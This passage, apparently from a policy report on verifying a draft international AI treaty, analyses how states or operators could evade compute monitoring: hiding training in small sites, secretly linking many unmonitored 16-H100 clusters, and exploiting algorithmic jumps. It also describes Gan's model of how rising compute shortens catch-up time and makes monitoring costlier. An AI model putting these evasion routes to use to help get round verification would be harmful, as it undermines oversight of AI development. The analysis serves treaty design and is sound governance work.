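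The verifier could compensate with lower training limits and faster inspections, but it would also have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail first, because a site with 1,000 chips is much harder to tell from an ordinary building than one with 10,000. An operator might also spread a training run over many small clusters, since the draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A hundred such groups could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 18 days if someone secretly connected them and found a way to train efficiently over slow links.

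The draft treaty's ban on research that makes AI more capable would slow this trend if states obeyed it. But progress sometimes comes in jumps. According to Scher and colleagues, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, as much as two years of ordinary progress. A verifier that had chosen its interval for the old methods might not learn of such a jump until afterwards.

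The time a breakout takes also shrinks if states keep adding chips while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals that pause the development of their best AI, with one about six months behind the other. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumes work catches up faster the later it starts. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it started two years in.

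In Gan's model, countries must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating when the catch-up time is shorter. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These times depend on assumed values for each country's gains and spending, so they illustrate the mechanism rather than predict when a real agreement would fail.

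Gan's catch-up times are much longer than most of the training runs in the worked example, because the follower has to do months of research as well as train a model. If catch-up time is the right measure of a breakout, 25 days to notice and respond would be fast enough even after two years of the pause. But the follower could do the research on chips that never missed a check-in, in which case the 25 days would start only when someone found other evidence of the research.
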